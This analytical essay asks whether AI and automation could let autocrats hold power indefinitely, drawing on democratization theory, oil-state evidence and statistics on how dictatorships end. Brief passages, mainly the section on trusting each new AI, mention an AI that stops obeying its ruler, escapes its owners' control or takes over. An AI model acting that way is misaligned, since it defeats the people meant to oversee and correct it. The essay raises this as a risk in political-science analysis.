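Workers can put pressure on a ruler much faster than taxpayers can. In October 1905 a general strike stopped Russia's railways and much of its industry, and before the end of the month Tsar Nicholas II promised an elected parliament. Once the danger had passed, he went back on much of this promise, dissolving parliament in 1906 and again in 1907, then changing the election law to favour landowners.

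### Why an elite might give up power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy around the difficulty of trusting such promises. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that European elites in the nineteenth century gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. Handouts would have cost the elites less, but everyone knew that they could stop paying once the unrest ended, while the vote was harder to take back. In Britain, where parliament greatly extended the vote in 1867 and 1884, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, although the First World War caused some of the increase.

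Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, sets out a version of the model. A small elite receives a share θ of the country's income. A revolution always succeeds if people attempt it, but it permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. Everyone outside the elite then divides what is left. If the elite concedes nothing, they will prefer a revolution when

θ > μ,

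which means that the elite takes a larger share of income than a revolution would destroy. Suppose the elite takes 60% and a revolution would destroy 40%. Everyone else now shares 40% of the country's income and would share 60% of it after a revolution, so they would be half as rich again. If a revolution would destroy 70%, they would have only 30% to share and would do better to put up with the elite.

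People can organise a revolution in some years but not in others. If they can do so often, they can expect regular handouts, and the elite can stay in power by providing them. If they rarely can, they know the handouts will soon stop, so the elite has to choose between granting the vote and using repression. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its time, created a welfare state.

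In the model, repression costs the elite a share κ of its income, but only in years when there is a threat. Democracy costs it something every year through higher taxes. Suppose democracy would cost the elite 10% of its income, a threat arises one year in five, and the elite cares about the future as much as the present. If repression costs 60% of a year's income, it averages 12% a year, so the elite grants the vote. If machines reduce the cost of repression to 30% of a year's income, it averages 6% a year and the elite represses instead. Cheaper repression doesn't change whether θ is greater than μ. People would still gain as much from a revolution, but they could no longer use the threat of one to win the vote.

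Automated production would probably make repression cheaper too, since much of its cost comes from closed factories and absent workers. Surveillance could make threats rarer, so the elite would have to pay for repression less often. If automation also gave the elite a larger share of income, the rest of the population would gain more from a revolution, but the elite would lose more from democracy and would be willing to spend more to prevent it.

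In *Democratization or Repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) argue that when people know exactly how strong the elite is, the elite concedes nothing if it can put down a revolt without loss. It makes a limited concession if it would lose a lot by using repression, and gives everyone the vote if it cannot use repression at all. If people are unsure of the elite's strength, a small concession may look like weakness and encourage a revolt. A ruler with untested machines might therefore be especially reluctant to compromise.

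There is some good evidence that fear of revolution spread democracy. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2011) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat each elite faced, and found strong support for the theory. For example, Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But news of a revolution can also inspire reformers, and this method cannot easily separate that effect from fear among rulers.

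Aidt and Franck found that political violence affected the 1831 election, which was essential to Britain's Reform Act of 1832. But when members of parliament voted on the bill, they responded to orderly demonstrations, meetings and petitions, not to violence.

### What oil did for rulers

Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when a ruler doesn't need broad taxation. An oil industry employs few people, and a government that controls it can fund itself by selling oil abroad.

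Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income, religion, past government and other differences. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people and bring the state less money, had no such effect.

Ross also tested why oil might hinder democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes tended to become more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%. Freedom from taxation therefore seems to explain only a small part of oil's effect. Ross reports in a footnote that he could no longer detect an effect of oil when he compared each country with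 itself over time.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made that kind of comparison with much more data, covering 163 countries and going back to 1800. They found no evidence that oil hindered democracy. In the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, the resources seemed to harm democracy in only eight and help it in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

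Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that both sides were partly right. Most of the early years contain little information, because as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then took over their oil industries, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

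Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the difference was fivefold. Many oil states did become more democratic during this period, as Haber and Menaldo had found, but other countries moved further and faster.

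The size of the effect is much less certain. Andersen and Ross estimated how a country's democracy score changed over five years when its oil income rose by about $2,600 per person. The score fell by 1 point out of 100 if they assumed that the effect of oil changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed that it changed in 1984. They admit they cannot prove that government takeovers of the oil industry caused the change. After 1980, democracy also spread especially fast in Latin America and eastern Europe, where few countries had much oil. Their models allow for this regional spread, but may not do so perfectly.

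In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) considers the evidence robust that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Smith and Waldner are more cautious in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. They suggest that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places, and point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. On balance, oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, but it does not guarantee their survival.

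### Why oil rulers still buy support

Rulers with oil revenue who hardly need to tax their people often pay them instead. In early 2011, after uprisings had toppled the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on wages, housing and benefits. Others pay much less. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang stayed in power throughout a huge oil boom while most of the population remained poor.

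Rulers funded by oil still need people to produce it, which is one reason to pay them. In the autumn of 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike, and production fell within weeks from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. The Shah had spent much of his oil money on the army, but this did not help him make the workers pump oil. He left the country in January 1979.

But a ruler who needs workers can still deny them power if he can easily replace them. About one in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work. The rulers share a good deal of the oil money with citizens, but if foreign workers strike, the rulers can deport them and recruit others. AI could put a country's own citizens in the same position as these foreign workers.

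A ruler with an automated economy might still pay his people because it would cost little of the state's income. Suppose a state has 20 million citizens and an income of $200 billion. Giving each citizen $2,000 a year would cost $40 billion, or 20% of its income. If automation raised the state's income to $2 trillion, the same payments would cost only 2%. A ruler might spend that much if he cared a little about his people or worried a little that his machines might fail.

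In Acemoglu's model, an elite that can repress people at no cost has no reason to pay them. A generous ruler might pay them anyway, but he could change his mind or leave power to a less generous successor, and citizens would have no way to force either of them to keep paying.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that income from AI would act like income from oil. Governments and companies that no longer earned their money from people's work would lose their reason to invest in those people. In their account, the process would begin with companies hiring fewer junior staff and continue with layoffs at higher and higher levels. It could end with whoever held power at the time keeping it permanently.

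In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a similar outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but extremely bad. He thinks AI might also bring abundance and more freedom than people have ever had.

Evidence from oil supports a weaker version of the argument. Andersen and Ross note that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies. Ross's 2001 estimates also suggest that oil harms democracy more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, discovering oil worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points out of 10 if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. By this comparison, AI would help existing dictators more than it would create new ones. But democracies with oil still needed most of their people to work, so AI that replaced those workers could be much more dangerous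 to democracies than oil was.

Who gets the money also matters. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to help autocrats only after they had taken the profits from foreign companies. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, and many of the leading ones are American. An autocrat elsewhere would have to build his own AI industry or pay foreigners for the service. If he paid foreigners, he would be more like an oil importer than an exporter. A government that could tax AI companies heavily would be in a better position.

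Another difference is that oil states can sell to foreigners who earn wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, many customers would lose their incomes. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, so this would seriously hurt companies at first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the economy could eventually grow without these customers, because a growing share of its output would go towards running and expanding AI systems.

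A LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected to its comparison of Norway, which has managed its oil wealth well, with the Congo, which has not. The two countries differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain the different outcomes. The commenter also thought the scenario assumed that AI would stop improving after it could do every job but before it became dangerous in itself. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a permanent human elite, but it offers ordinary people little reassurance, since an AI that escaped its owners' control would not need workers either.

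### How far rulers still depend on workers

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as the *International Business Times* reported that December. If the share stays that low, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It was around 58% in 1970, so much of the fall happened long before modern AI. (Kulveit and colleagues give a figure of about 60% for the past century, but they use a different measure, so the gap between 60% and 49.6% does not show what AI has done.)

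The US government still depends heavily on taxes from people who work. In the 2024 budget year, personal income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue, while corporate taxes supplied about 11%. Most of the personal income tax came from pay, though some came from investments.

Labour's share of income can fall even when employers need workers as much as before. Suppose a country's workers earn $60 billion and its companies make $40 billion in profit, so labour's share is 60%. If companies raise their prices and profits rise to $60 billion, labour's share falls to 50%, although the same people are doing the same work. If they all stopped working, the economy would lose far more than half its output, because most machines would soon stop too.

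A small group can have a lot of power if nobody else can do its work. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers, roughly one in 3,500 American workers, closed ports from Maine to Texas. After three days their employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, and the final contract also limited automation.

Workers can also lose their power before labour's share of income falls much. Suppose clerks earn $50,000 a year and AI becomes able to do the same job for $45,000. The clerks might keep their jobs by accepting a 10% pay cut, and labour's share would fall only a little. But if they then went on strike, their employer could replace them all with AI at no extra cost.

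## Whether such a regime could last

A ruler with machines to fight and work for him would still grow old, employ ambitious people and coexist with other states. How long his regime lasted would depend on how often these bring a regime down, and past dictatorships give some idea of that.

### How dictatorships have ended

Of the 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues recorded, 54 were still in power when the data ended in 2010. The median regime lasted 14 years. Military regimes and personalist ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, typically lasted 8 years. In an average year about 13% of military regimes fell, compared with about 2% of monarchies, although the data include only 19 monarchies. Regimes that rule through a dominant party last about twice as long as those that don't, according to Majalla's *Paths to Power*, which reviews a later book by the same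 researchers.

Coups used to be the greatest danger to authoritarian regimes. Frantz and colleagues extended the data to 2017 and found that coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9% of the regimes that fell and protests ended 23%.

The figures for elections are less clear. Frantz and colleagues say elections and protests are tied as the most common way regimes have ended since 2000. But in an article that Kling quotes in *1984 finally has arrived*, the same three researchers count 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 through elections and 10 through protests. Many of the elections followed mass protests, so the researchers may have classified some cases differently in the two places. The other regimes fell to coups, insurgents or foreign armies, or ended when their own leaders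 changed the rules. Splits in the elite are not counted separately and usually appear as coups or rule changes.

Foreign occupation on its own ended only three regimes between 1946 and 2010, in the Dominican Republic, Afghanistan and Iraq. In some other countries, foreign troops helped domestic opponents overthrow the government.

Surveillance probably did not cause the fall in coups. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz link the decline to the end of the Cold War, when Western powers' aims abroad changed. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% by the time they wrote. Coups could become common again. Djuve and colleagues found that they came in waves that peaked in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s.

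The yearly risk that a dictatorship will end has hardly changed, although the typical dictatorship has lasted longer since 2000. It lasted about 10 years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since, according to figures in Democracy Digest. In the later period, 44 dictatorships ended in 18 years, which is about 4.5% a year with roughly 54 in power. Between 1946 and 2010, there were 226 endings in a combined 4,587 years of rule, or about 4.9% a year. The typical age has probably risen because fewer new dictatorships have appeared, while old ones such as China's and North Korea's have survived. Frantz and colleagues also found only a small link between digital repression and survival, which could be due to chance.

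### What a small yearly risk adds up to

The annual hazard is the chance that a regime still standing at the start of a year falls during it. If the hazard is *h* every year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Annual hazard | Median life | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
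| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% |

Suppose a ruler faces the 5% annual risk of losing power that has been normal since 1946, and machines then eliminate every way he could fall except one, which carries a risk of 1% a year. His regime's chance of surviving a century would rise from 0.6% to 37%, so the regime would still probably fall within the century.

A remaining risk of 1% a year is realistic. Protests, elections and coups together ended about 33 of the 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. If machines had prevented all 33 and nothing else had changed, the other 11 would still have fallen, a rate of about 1.1% a year. The risk might be higher, because preventing one kind of overthrow can make another more likely. An officer who would have waited for protests to remove the ruler may kill him instead.

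Regimes also differ in how likely they are to fall, so the average risk understates how many will last a long time. Suppose half of all new regimes have an 8% chance of falling each year and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is 5%, and if every regime faced that risk, only 0.6% would last a century. With the split, nearly 7% would, almost all of them from the safer half. A ruler with excellent machines might face an even lower risk than that half.

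### Rivals inside the palace

Surveillance and obedient machines would make a coup harder, but the people who ran them could still conspire, so the guardianship dilemma would remain. They might not need many helpers. Muammar Gaddafi took over Libya in 1969 with a few allies and 48 rounds of ammunition, according to Majalla.

Machines might also make party-led dictatorships less durable, because a leader who no longer needed his party's members could stop consulting them. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that concentrating power in one man makes military-led regimes last longer but party-led ones end sooner. A party lets ambitious people rise without overthrowing anyone, and machines would not replace that, even if they could supply the cooperation the ruler now gets from party members.

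A ruler without a party has strong reasons to fight to the end, and would be unlikely to negotiate while he still controlled his machines. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist rulers who lost power faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of those who had led dominant-party regimes.

### Succession

Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed around 55. More dictators may therefore die in office, but their regimes usually outlast them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten.

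A ruler who had replaced his officials with machines might leave a bigger gap when he died. *Why Dictatorships Fall* warns that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he held great power personally, and this ruler would have held more than anyone before him.

In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare suggests two ways AI could solve the problem of a ruler's death. AI might help scientists extend the ruler's life, or it might control the army and police after he dies and keep pursuing his goals.

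*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how the second could work. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders' wishes differently. An AI system could store those wishes in detail and answer new questions about them. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

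Software can also check itself against exact copies. Suppose there are three copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and the system repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The check fails only if at least two copies are damaged in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three would have to be damaged, and the chance falls to about 0.001%.

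Copies protect the ruler's goals against accidents, but not against someone with the authority to change all of them at once. The ruler will probably want that authority while he is alive, in case the AI misunderstands him. If he keeps it, his heirs or engineers may get hold of it when he dies. Giving it up would mean obeying the AI for the rest of his life, and few dictators have been willing to share power even with their sons.

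### Economic failure

Djuve and colleagues found that regimes of all kinds are more likely to break down in poor countries and when growth is slow. Low income was linked especially closely to popular uprisings, so a recession should be less dangerous to a ruler whose machines can stop an uprising. North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and it did so without advanced technology.

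AI might also make economic failure less likely. Central planners used to struggle because factory managers lied to them and nobody could process all the information they needed. With automation, planners could get output data directly from factories, and software could process far more information than people could.

But a ruler who fears change may block new businesses and inventions that would make his country richer. Growth could suffer more as he ages. *No Country for Old Men*, which examines dictators in 116 countries, finds that growth slows as a dictator's expected time in power gets shorter. Slow growth might not cause a revolt against a ruler with good machines, but after several decades it could leave his country much weaker than its neighbours.

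### Other states

Tokugawa Japan, which Djuve and colleagues date from 1615, lasted about 250 years without modern surveillance. Its rulers, the shoguns, banned most travel abroad and limited European trade to a small Dutch post at Nagasaki. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand access to Japanese ports, and the government had no forces that could fight them. Its concessions discredited it at home, and in 1868 rebels armed partly with Western rifles overthrew it.

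Nuclear weapons now protect some rulers from invasion, and AI could strengthen their other defences. Foreign occupation has rarely ended a dictatorship since 1946, but the data begin just after a war that destroyed the regimes in Germany, Italy and Japan. Djuve and colleagues found that wars between states, like coups, ended regimes in waves, so 65 years with few such endings are weak evidence about the next 500 years.

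Foreign rivals can also weaken a ruler without invading, by arming his opponents, breaking into his computers or refusing to sell him chips. Clare responds that the first country with very advanced AI might become stronger than all the others combined. It could then watch its rivals and attack any that began to catch up. This would prevent such interference, but controlling the world is a far bigger task than controlling one country, and other governments would have strong reason to act before they fell so far behind.

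### Trusting each new AI

A ruler who uses AI to protect himself from officers, heirs and foreign enemies depends on it more with each task he gives it. If it stopped obeying him, he might have nobody else to protect him. Developers cannot yet fully control advanced models, as Anthropic's security tests showed, though better methods may solve this.

The ruler would still have to decide when to upgrade his AI. If he kept the same system for decades, foreign rivals with newer ones might learn to break into it, but replacing it would mean trusting a new one. If he replaced his main system every five years and each replacement had a 5% chance of going fatally wrong, the replacements alone would carry a risk of about 1% a year.

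A world ruler with no rivals could avoid this risk by never upgrading the AI, but the ruler of a single country probably could not. If the AI took over, his regime would end, although his subjects might be no freer.

### Whether the next ruler inherits the machines

Authoritarian rule often outlasts any single regime. Geddes and colleagues compare their figures with two datasets that measure unbroken periods of autocracy, whoever is in charge. The median period is 23 years in one and 28 in the other, roughly twice the life of the median regime. We would expect about this if 5% of regimes fall each year and half of those give way to democracy, because autocracy then ends in 2.5% of these countries a year, which gives a median of about 27 years.

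Automation could make this gap much wider. An officer who seized power would also get the cameras, databases and robots, as the Taliban got the Afghan government's pay records. The way a ruler falls also affects whether democracy follows. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five autocracies that ended by force became democracies, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders.

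Suppose that only force could remove a ruler with such machines, and that one in five of these removals led to democracy. If each regime still had a 5% chance of falling each year, autocracy itself would have only a 1% chance of ending. The median period of autocracy would be 69 years, although the median regime would last only 14. This may exaggerate the effect, because rulers who fall by force tend to govern countries where democracy was already unlikely.

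### Estimates for the next thousand years

Most people who write about extremely long-lasting regimes worry about totalitarian ones. Kotkin's *The Weakness of the Strongmen* describes how the political scientist Juan Linz distinguished totalitarian regimes from authoritarian ones. An authoritarian ruler tolerates some independent groups, while a totalitarian one concentrates all power in one place and imposes an ideology on everyone.

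The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known estimate in his 2008 chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He argues that past totalitarian regimes ended because they lost a war, as Hitler's did, or because a leader died and his successors relaxed the system, as happened after Mao.

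In an extract from his work on Econlib (2005), Caplan calls succession "the key to longevity". Future leaders of a totalitarian state learn about freer countries and may lose faith in their own system. Alexander Yakovlev, for example, spent ten years as Soviet ambassador to Canada before helping to design Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. A world government would have no freer countries for its officials to visit and no foreign army to fear. Caplan thinks that better surveillance, longer lives for leaders and technology that changes people's behaviour could make it even more stable.

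His 5% estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. He would lower it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if the number fell to one. So his estimate is mainly about the danger of a single world government, and it gives little support to the idea that a dictator could make his rule permanent in one country among many.

Clare, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimates a chance below 1% that, over roughly the next century, a totalitarian regime will emerge, gain control of much of the world and entrench itself. He thinks a dictator who had the necessary technology and tried to do this would have about a 5% chance of success, partly because so many people would resist. For the total to be below 1%, the chance that the technology arrives and somebody tries must be below 20%. A reader who was sure of both would get 5%. Clare calls the calculation highly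 simplified and all the numbers very uncertain.

In an earlier profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the risk much lower than Caplan did. But Caplan's 5% was the chance of such a regime emerging within ten centuries, which is about 0.5% a century if spread evenly. Clare and Caplan may therefore disagree very little.

Finnveden and colleagues make a stronger claim about what technology would allow. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This requires AI that reliably pursues the goals people give it. It also requires powerful states to agree on those goals, or one state to defeat the rest. Finnveden and colleagues don't predict that anyone will set up such an institution.

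Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, will begin within ten years. It predicts that many new ways of making power last would quickly follow. Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that ruled the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to the claim that such a power could last forever, but it doesn't rule out one lasting until then.

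### Lasting decades and lasting indefinitely

Rulers can stay in power for decades without advanced surveillance or automated force. The Communists ruled Russia for 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. If regimes fell at the same rate as monarchies, about 2% a year, more than half would survive for 30 years. Surveillance and automated force could plausibly reduce other autocracies' risk to that level, since they would only have to block some of the usual ways regimes fall.

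Lasting indefinitely is far harder. To have an even chance of surviving 1,000 years, a regime needs an average risk of collapse of about 0.07% a year. To have the same chance of surviving a million years, it needs a yearly risk of about one in 1.4 million. It would have to keep the risk that low through every change of ruler, every new weapon and every replacement of its AI.

Past cases cannot prove that this is impossible, and future data could take several lifetimes to settle the question. Among 50 autocracies, an annual hazard of 0.1% would produce one collapse every 20 years on average, and a hazard of 0.01% would produce one every 200 years.

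A regime could do permanent damage without lasting for millions of years. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the earlier 80,000 Hours profile, calls a terrible regime an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, so that its fall is much more likely to lead to collapse or extinction than to recovery. If all those chances remain when the regime ends, he calls it a dark age.
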